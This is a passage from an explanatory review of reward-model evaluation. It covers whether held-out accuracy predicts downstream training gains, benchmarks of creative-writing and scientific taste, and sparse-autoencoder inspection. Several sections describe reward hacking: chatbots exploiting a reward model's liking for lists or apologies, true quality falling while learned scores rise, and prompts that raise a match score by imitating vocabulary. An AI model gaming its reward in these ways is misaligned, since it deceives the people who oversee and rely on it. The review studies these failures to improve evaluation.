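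Shang and colleagues used this theory to design a version of accuracy that ignores mistakes unlikely to do harm, such as those where every rejected answer scores below the chatbot's average. They tested it with 13 reward models on four language models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

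### Checking the reasons as well as the verdicts

A reward model that chooses the right answer for a bad reason may pass that reason on to the system it trains. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to contain a bulleted list. If a reward model prefers it because of the list, a chatbot trained with that reward model may learn to write lists.

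Lai and colleagues compared two reward models that write an explanation before they choose the better response. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B was 74.7% accurate and Qwen3-14B was 74.1% accurate. When the researchers trained the same chatbot with each model, it kept improving with Qwen3-14B but got much worse with RRM-32B, although its reward rose steadily in both cases. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its explanation failed to match the reference explanation 59% of the time, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

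A proposed fidelity score counts a choice as correct only if the explanation also matches the reference. On HelpSteer3, its correlation with the trained chatbots' performance was 0.947, compared with 0.366 for accuracy.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the coefficients appear to rest on only seven reward models. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.366 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.9. Lai and colleagues list the final results for all of them except RRM-32B. For the six listed, the correlation is about 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for fidelity, so most of the apparent failure of accuracy comes from RRM-32B. That model's failure was serious, and accuracy did not predict it, but a single case is little evidence of how well accuracy ranks reward models in general.

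A controlled comparison in the same study is better evidence. The researchers trained two reward models from the same starting point on the same data, rewarding one for correct choices and the other only for correct choices with matching explanations. At the larger size, requiring matching explanations raised accuracy from 75.5% to 76.3% and raised the average score of chatbots trained with the reward models from 59.4 to 61.7. The smaller size showed a similar gain. As with EnGRICH's critiques, supervising the reasons seems to improve the reward model in a way that accuracy mostly doesn't measure.

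A fidelity score still depends on its references. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, wrote them, using human annotators' comments where the dataset had any, and also judged whether explanations matched them. People who checked 53 of its verdicts largely agreed. Explanations can also match the references more closely without any improvement in judgement. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a case in which a changed prompt raised the measured match from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the reference's vocabulary, but the model became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

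### A benchmark of personal preferences

The skills tests in these studies are not close measures of what people value. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by testing whether reward models can predict what suits an individual. Each of its 2,830 questions comes from a real user, with a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covers the items on the list and one that avoids them. Human raters found both answers good in general but rated the second very low on meeting the user's needs. The best reward model chose the first answer 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject.

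Ma and colleagues then used six reward models to improve a very small chatbot and ranked the reward models by the results. The rank correlation with the benchmark was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. For two rival benchmarks, one derived from PRISM, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14. The most useful reward model scored highest on the new benchmark, but the second most useful scored lowest, with an average accuracy of 54%.

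These figures don't support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a chatbot. If six reward models were put in random order, the rank correlation would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time and 0.26 about a third of the time. The researchers answer that they measured each reward model's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. That makes the accuracies reliable, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

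Reinforcement learning also made some of the chatbots worse. Two of the six trained chatbots met fewer of the users' needs on average than the untrained one, and four met fewer on arts and entertainment. This may well be because Ma and colleagues had switched off the usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot.

### Pushing too hard on a learned score

Every learned score has errors, and optimising for the score tends to favour answers that benefit from them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Such an error does little harm while apologies are rare. But a chatbot trained against this reward model can raise its score by apologising more, so the error matters more as training continues.

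Typically, true quality rises at first and then falls, while the learned score keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an example in which a language model was trained on medical questions. A separate, more trusted score, used to check progress, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, even as the training score climbed to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

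Researchers measure how hard they are optimising by the divergence between the new system and the original, which is zero if both give every answer with the same probability. For best-of-N sampling, the usual formula for this divergence is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

or about 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the average gain in true quality can't exceed

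σ√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is how much answers vary in quality, K is the divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. With 10,000 comparisons and p at 1%, the logarithm is about 5.3. Beyond a divergence of 5.3, roughly the best of 545 answers, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks making the system worse. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%.

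Aouad and colleagues had a large reward model stand in for people and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its judgements. The best true quality the smaller models could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although a plain logarithm fitted nearly as well. The researchers haven't yet tested this relationship on human preferences. If it holds there, a very large preference dataset has quickly diminishing returns as training data. It would still be valuable as a test set, because detecting small differences between methods takes many comparisons.

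Some scoring errors do not make performance decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that a score that is always too high by the same amount still ranks answers perfectly, so picking the best of N does no harm however large N is. Errors matter when they favour behaviour that optimisation can produce more of. A single measure of true performance can also hide such behaviour. In the robot experiments in *CriticHack* (2026), optimising against a learned reward could make a robot both succeed at its task more often and act on the wrong object more often. The reward model's good overall accuracy had concealed its weakness on those cases.

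### Testing methods by the systems they produce

Held-out accuracy is reasonable for ruling out methods that have learned very little. But once several methods do fairly well, especially near the noise ceiling, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence that a method will produce a better system.

If a benchmark varies only the method, its designers can build every reward model on the same language model that they will later train with it. This avoids the mismatch that led to poor results with the Llama-based reward models. Razin and colleagues' theory suggests that the ranking of methods could still depend on which system is trained, so the designers should train several.

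It should also test each system at several levels of divergence. A method that looks best after light optimisation may fall behind after more, and reporting only the best point would hide this. The chatbots trained in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters, so someone would need to check whether the ranking holds for much larger systems.

The harder problem is that a fixed dataset contains no judgements of the new answers a trained system gives. Razin, Shang and Aouad and their colleagues got around this by treating another reward model's score as the truth. This is cheaper than paying people to judge the answers, but a system could exploit errors which that model shares with the one used in training, and the test would count this as an improvement. A benchmark about human values needs people to judge at least a sample of the new answers. Researchers could collect these judgements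 for a few dozen methods and check whether held-out accuracy ranks the methods the same way. If it does, others could rely on held-out accuracy for similar methods.

Accuracy may be a better guide for a recommender like Tournesol's than for a chatbot, because choosing the top videos from a catalogue is a form of best-of-N sampling. But the optimisation is still strong. By the formula above, picking the best of 35,000 videos gives a divergence of about 9.5, more than Aouad and colleagues reached with 8,192 answers. Video makers also respond to whatever a recommender promotes. If confident presenters score well, more presenters will act confident, and the catalogue will fill with videos that exploit the score's errors. A benchmark on today's videos can't measure how well a method would handle those future videos.

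## Can the data model what experts find valuable?

Shimi also proposed using Tournesol's data to model what experts recommend. Tournesol can't yet support this, because it assigns trust by email domain and doesn't identify who is an expert in what. Researchers have tried similar approaches in creative writing, science, news and online discussion, each time using some stand-in for expert judgement.

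Some projects pay trained professionals to rate content. These ratings come closest to what Shimi had in mind, but they are expensive and record the views of a few people who follow the project's definition of quality. Other projects use a community's votes, which are cheap and reflect the views of thousands of readers, most of whom aren't experts. A third approach uses records of what experts do in their ordinary work, such as citing a paper or accepting it for a journal. Experts do these things for many reasons, though, and a researcher may cite a paper because it is wrong.

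### Readers' votes on short stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) contains pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to a prompt and readers vote on it. The story with more upvotes counts as the better one. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

A story that appears early has more time to collect votes, so the team kept a pair only if the more popular story appeared later. They also dropped pairs with similar vote counts and stories with fewer than ten upvotes. The longer story still won in 65% of pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

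This filtering helped more than extra data did. The team trained the same small model on 395,000 pairs chosen without the timing rule, and on 1.03 million pairs that followed the timing rule but weren't balanced for length. Accuracy levelled off at about 65% with the first set and 70% with the second, both lower than with the 43,827 filtered pairs. The test pairs had gone through the same filters, which gives the filtered training data some advantage, but the result is still good evidence that curation helps.

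The best of the trained reward models predicted the more popular story 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of ten language models that had no such training, was right 73% of the time.

Fein and colleagues then had two OpenAI models write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts. They asked 46 crowd workers to compare the stories that a trained reward model had scored highest and lowest. The workers chose the high-scoring story 57% of the time and the low-scoring one 41% of the time. The result is a modest success, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easier to tell apart than an average pair. Some of the drop from 78% probably comes from disagreement between individuals, since a vote total combines many readers' judgments and each worker judged alone. Crowd workers aren't literary experts either, so the study doesn't show whether upvotes match expert opinion.

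### Trained annotators' ratings of creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents WritingPreferenceBench, which uses trained annotators instead of votes. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product reviews, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. Automatic screening removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the task. Eleven annotators, each with eight hours of training, then scored responses from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative enough to publish.

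A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators preferred the same response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The team describes the pairs as matched for length, but in English the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, although the medians are closer (about 960 and 790). A method that always chose the longer text might therefore do better than chance, and anyone using the benchmark should report that baseline.

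The team tested seven existing reward models. Four only give each text a score, and three write out some reasoning before they choose.

| Reward model | Writes reasoning first | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | No | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | No | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | No | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Yes | 56.8% | 50.3% |
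| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Yes | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Ying and colleagues report 52.7% for reward models that don't reason and 81.8% for those that do, and suggest that judging creative work may require explicit reasoning. But 52.7% is an average of four models in two languages, while 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, about the same as RM-Mistral-7B, which doesn't reason, so something other than reasoning must explain much of RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B's lead. The 52.7% average also includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics. AceMath's English scores are identical to those of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork model in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

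The team also stresses that scores vary widely by genre. On Chinese poetry, for example, they range from 18.2% to 81.8%. Nearly all the scores for that genre are multiples of one eleventh, so it probably has only 11 pairs. Random guessing would produce a score at least as extreme as either of these about 7% of the time. The results for English scripts are more worrying. Three large language models agreed with the annotators on 17.4% of the pairs, probably 4 out of 23, and random guessing would score that low less than once in 700 attempts. These models seem to have consistently favoured the scripts that the annotators liked less.

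Newer models haven't done much better. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 263 of the pairs, each in both orders. The models scored between about 51% and 64%. GPT-5.2 got 52.7%, or 57.2% with a list of criteria to follow. Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model, scored highest. There seem to be no published scores for the strongest models of late 2026.

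The 78% on LitBench and the 53% here come from models with different training and from different kinds of text, so they don't show that experts' taste is harder to predict than readers' taste. LitBench's best models had trained on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum, while the models in the table had no training on these annotators' choices. People wrote LitBench's stories, and language models wrote the others. A cleaner comparison would be to ask trained annotators to judge a few hundred LitBench pairs and count how often they agree with the votes.

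### Predicting which papers get cited

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict from titles and abstracts which of two scientific papers had more citations. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted through 2024 on arXiv, a site for research papers. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, and one had clearly more citations. Without this matching, a model could do well by choosing older papers or papers from larger fields.

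The models reason about each pair of papers and then choose one, and training rewards correct choices. In the tests, a model receives every pair twice, in both orders, and gets credit only if it is right both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first paper would score zero. The smallest model scored 5.3% before training, so it was mostly choosing by position, and part of its later improvement came from no longer doing so. The table shows the results for the best model, which has 30 billion parameters.

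| What the model had to predict | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of papers from the main test set | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations of papers published in 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations of physics papers, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Reviewers' scores at a machine-learning conference | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention to papers | 78.1% | 86.3% |

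The 2025 result is encouraging because the training data ended in 2024. But the 2025 papers had little time to collect citations, so the test covers early popularity rather than the long-term impact the team wants to predict. The improvement carries over only partly to other fields. Training on computer science alone gave 70.9% accuracy on physics papers, compared with 81.2% for training on all fields.

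Specialised training may also matter less as general models improve. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without this training. With 1,000 test pairs, a lead of about one point could easily be due to chance.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train an idea generator. The generator reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up studies. The judge compares every proposal with every other, and each proposal's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Three language models preferred the larger trained generator's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5% of papers.

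Most of this improvement didn't depend on learning from citations. When the team used the same judge model without its citation training, the generator still won 73.0% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed studies, so the experiment shows that language models rate the ideas favorably, which is weaker evidence than favorable ratings from a panel of scientists. The team acknowledges this and suggests testing some of the ideas.

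### Predicting where papers appear

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal prestige instead of citations. They and other specialists sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers. They then reduced each article to a short pitch containing only its research question and theory, and trained models to predict its journal's tier from the pitch. The accuracy of the best model in each field ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, compared with 25% for random guessing.

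For management research, they also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers to judge the same 120 pitches.

| Who or what predicted the tier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Editors and board members, individually | 36.2% |
| Editors and board members, by majority (89 pitches without a tie) | 41.6% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Junior researchers, by majority (103 pitches without a tie) | 40.8% |
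| Eleven general-purpose language models, on average | 31.1% |
| Best model trained on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The trained model clearly predicts journal tiers better than the editors do, but this doesn't show that it has better judgement, because the study counts the journal's tier as the right answer. Editors normally read the methods and results too, and a paper with an ordinary question may have reached a top journal because its data were excellent. The model had also trained on 4,479 pitches labelled with their tiers, while the editors received no such examples.

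The junior researchers' results suggest that random error isn't the main reason for people's low scores. Pooling about 21 of their ratings per pitch should remove most individual mistakes, yet accuracy rose only to 40.8%. They may have shared a view of quality that differs from the journals' decisions, or drawn the lines between tiers in different places. The editors' ratings provide some evidence for the second explanation, since the editors hardly agreed on exact tiers (a chance-corrected agreement of 0.047) but agreed moderately (0.307) when the measure gave credit for near misses.

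The general-purpose models had a similar problem. GPT-5.2 picked the higher-tier pitch from a pair 78.7% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 77.3% of the time. Training GPT-4.1 on journal tiers raised its score from 76.0% to 84.3%. So these models could rank pitches reasonably well but couldn't match the four labels, and a preference dataset needs only the ranking. The editors didn't take the paired test, so nobody knows how far behind the models they would have been.

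A model might also succeed by learning which topics each top journal tends to publish. Gong and colleagues cite the near-chance results of untrained models as evidence against such shortcuts. But an untrained model hasn't learned the team's tiers, and a trained one could connect those tiers with topics. The team also tested management-trained models on the other seven fields, where the journals were different. The largest model fell from 55.0% to an average of 37.9%, so some of what it learned applies elsewhere, but much of it is specific to management. Testing on management journals left out of the training data would show how much of the management-specific part is knowledge of particular journals.

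Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles from after June 2025, while the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many articles in the top tier. The team thinks journals have become more selective and recommends regular retraining.

### Experts who want different things

Citations and journal tiers pool the judgements of many experts, so they can't show where two experts disagree. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals, and some made opposite choices on the same pairs.

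The method scores every proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It starts with the same weights for everyone, then adjusts them for each researcher using 15 of that person's comparisons. It can also add rules for particular situations if they improve predictions on comparisons not used for fitting.

The method scored 0.693 on ten further comparisons per person. The score counts a prediction only if it is correct with the options in both orders, and it gives more weight to confident choices. Putting the 15 comparisons in a language model's prompt scored 0.479, but the shared weights and rules scored 0.680 without any personalising. Personalising therefore added 0.013, which is equivalent to about one more correct answer across the 70 test comparisons. The study is good evidence that experts disagree, but much weaker evidence that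 15 comparisons are enough to learn how they differ.

The shared part of the model was trained on preferences from a panel of language models, so it didn't come from experts' verdicts either. The panel used evidence that emerged after each proposal, such as results and later papers.

In a separate trial, 20 researchers from several fields used the system to explore proposals. When the system and a language model given the same history ranked proposals differently, users engaged more with the system's suggestion in 68% of the cases that weren't ties. Inspecting or refining a proposal is a sign of interest, but it doesn't show that the researcher would still value the proposal after working on it.

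Fan and colleagues mention another benchmark called TASTE, unrelated to the designers' one, which consists of experts' choices between AI safety research proposals. Collecting experts' comparisons directly, and recording who made each one, is close to what Shimi wanted from Tournesol.

### News and online discussion

Some broadcasters already collect judgements about what is valuable and feed them into their recommenders. Meese and Herbertson (2025) report in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* that journalists at Swedish Radio label their own stories by how well they serve public-service goals. The Dutch public broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of programmes they have watched.

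Meese and Herbertson propose a broader version of NPO's survey, which they call civic ground truth. They would collect a month of articles from a popular Australian news site and ask a nationally representative sample to rate some of them for personal and public interest. A model would then predict ratings for other articles from features of their headlines, such as how emotional or surprising they are. This approach could correct for unrepresentative contributors like Tournesol's. But one feature is how many people look up the headline's names on Wikipedia, so the model could learn to treat fame as civic value.

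They hadn't yet run the survey when they published the proposal. They warn that the survey won't be usable as a benchmark, because it doesn't transfer directly to the datasets that recommender researchers normally use. The survey also asks what the public considers important, which may differ from what specialists in a subject would recommend.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict which comments a community approves of. It used 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities about subjects such as games, science, personal finance and politics. Comments in the top 5% of their community by votes counted as valued, and those in the bottom 70% as not valued. Leaving out the fairly popular comments in between makes the task easier.

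The best model, a fairly small language model trained separately for each community, ranked a random valued comment above a random other comment about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger models working only from instructions reached at most 62%, even when given the community's description and the comment being answered.

With basic instructions, these larger models missed over 80% of the valued comments. Goyal and colleagues read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, swearing and references that only regulars would understand. It also accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or too simple for communities such as r/AskHistorians. The second mistake matters more for modelling experts, because Ana may similarly mistake confidence for accuracy.

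The team concludes that no single notion of quality fits all communities. The examples support this, but the scores support it only weakly. A single model trained on all 15 communities reached 73%, one point below the separate models, and results varied by about four points between communities. Most of what the models learned therefore seems to be common to all the communities.

### Popularity or quality

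An obvious objection to votes and citations is that they reward popularity. Gong and colleagues raise it against citations, which build up over years, depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' connections, and don't exist yet when a reviewer has to judge an idea.

Tong and colleagues tested some of these possibilities. They compared papers linked to the same computer science professor, from the same three months and the same narrow field, so that a famous name or university couldn't determine the result. They also compared papers on closely matched topics. In both tests, training still improved the two main models by 8 to 12 percentage points.

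Their best reply is that the model also predicts the scores of reviewers, who are experts and have read the paper. Its success in predicting online attention is harder to interpret, because a model that had learned popularity would also predict this. In one published example, the model's reasoning includes "citation momentum" and how quickly work on a topic goes out of date. This is a sensible way to predict citations, which is what the model was instructed to do, but a scientist could judge value quite differently.

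Researchers could separate the two explanations by collecting pairs in which one paper had better reviews and the other had more citations. If the model usually chose the more cited paper, it would have learned mainly to predict popularity. The team accepts that its controls can't remove every citation bias, and that some important papers attract few citations at first.

The same problem affects votes. Goyal and colleagues concede that a comment's score depends partly on when it appeared, how visible it was, and whether people were following earlier voters. Their comments date from 2016 and 2017, and Goyal and colleagues didn't control for timing. LitBench did, but Fein and colleagues note that people also upvote for social reasons, and that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged.

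Journal decisions are available much sooner than citations, but they have their own biases. Gong and colleagues warn that a model trained on these decisions may learn to favour small advances and established ways of thinking over new ones. If a university used such a model to choose projects, the chosen projects could make the next set of journal records even more conventional.

### Reading the criteria out of the model

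A model can predict expert judgement accurately without showing what the experts look for. To find that out, Shimi suggested microscope AI, an idea from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah in which people examine a trained model's internals to see what it has learned. If this worked, people could learn what good judges notice without relying on the judges to explain it, which they often can't.

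A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes. As a language model reads a text, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers, x, that mean little to a person. The autoencoder converts them into a longer list of features, and each feature has the value

f = max(0, w·x + b)

where w is that feature's own list of weights and b is a constant. Most features are zero for any given text. Training makes the autoencoder reconstruct the original numbers from the few features that aren't, which encourages each feature to stand for something recognisable, such as a joke or a calculation.

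*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this to a reward model. The researchers collected the texts that activated each feature, asked GPT-4o to describe what they had in common, and checked whether people tended to favour or disfavour the feature. One feature that people tended to favour responded to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Another responded to structured, analytical content such as calculations and programming.

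*SparseRM* (2025) builds a preference model from a small number of such features. On a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most important features directly concerned whether a statement is correct, including one described as "WRONG, untrue remarks". Another responded to concluding or summarising statements, which could be a useful sign of a careful answer or a shortcut like the confident presenter.

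Finding such shortcuts may be the most practical use of microscope AI for a value-learning benchmark. When two methods tie on held-out accuracy, as in Ana's case, their features might show whether one relies on confidence. However, GPT-4o can misdescribe a feature, and a feature that correlates with people's preferences may not be the reason for them. To check for both problems, researchers could rewrite a text so that only that feature changes, then see whether the model's score and the experts' verdict both change.

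These studies used data about ordinary preferences and truthfulness, and didn't try to recover experts' criteria. It may be easier to design a model from the start so that people can read its criteria, as with the six in Fan and colleagues' model or CoVal's rubrics. But the designers choose most of those criteria in advance, so the model is less likely to reveal one that nobody had thought of.

Gong and colleagues think much expert judgement is tacit, meaning experts can use it but can't put it into words. As evidence, they report that a model trained to reason in words before choosing a tier scored 40.3%, while models trained to name the tier directly scored 55% to 59%. Written reasoning also lowered accuracy on LitBench, from 78% to 72%. But Tong and colleagues' judge and the best model on WritingPreferenceBench both write out their reasoning and do well, so it isn't clear that reasoning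 in words is what lowers accuracy.

What researchers can learn by inspecting a trained model depends on its labels. A model trained on citations can at best show what gets a paper cited, and one trained on Tournesol's current data would show what the platform's contributors recommend. To learn what medical experts value in a video about vaccines, researchers would first have to ask enough of them to compare such videos.
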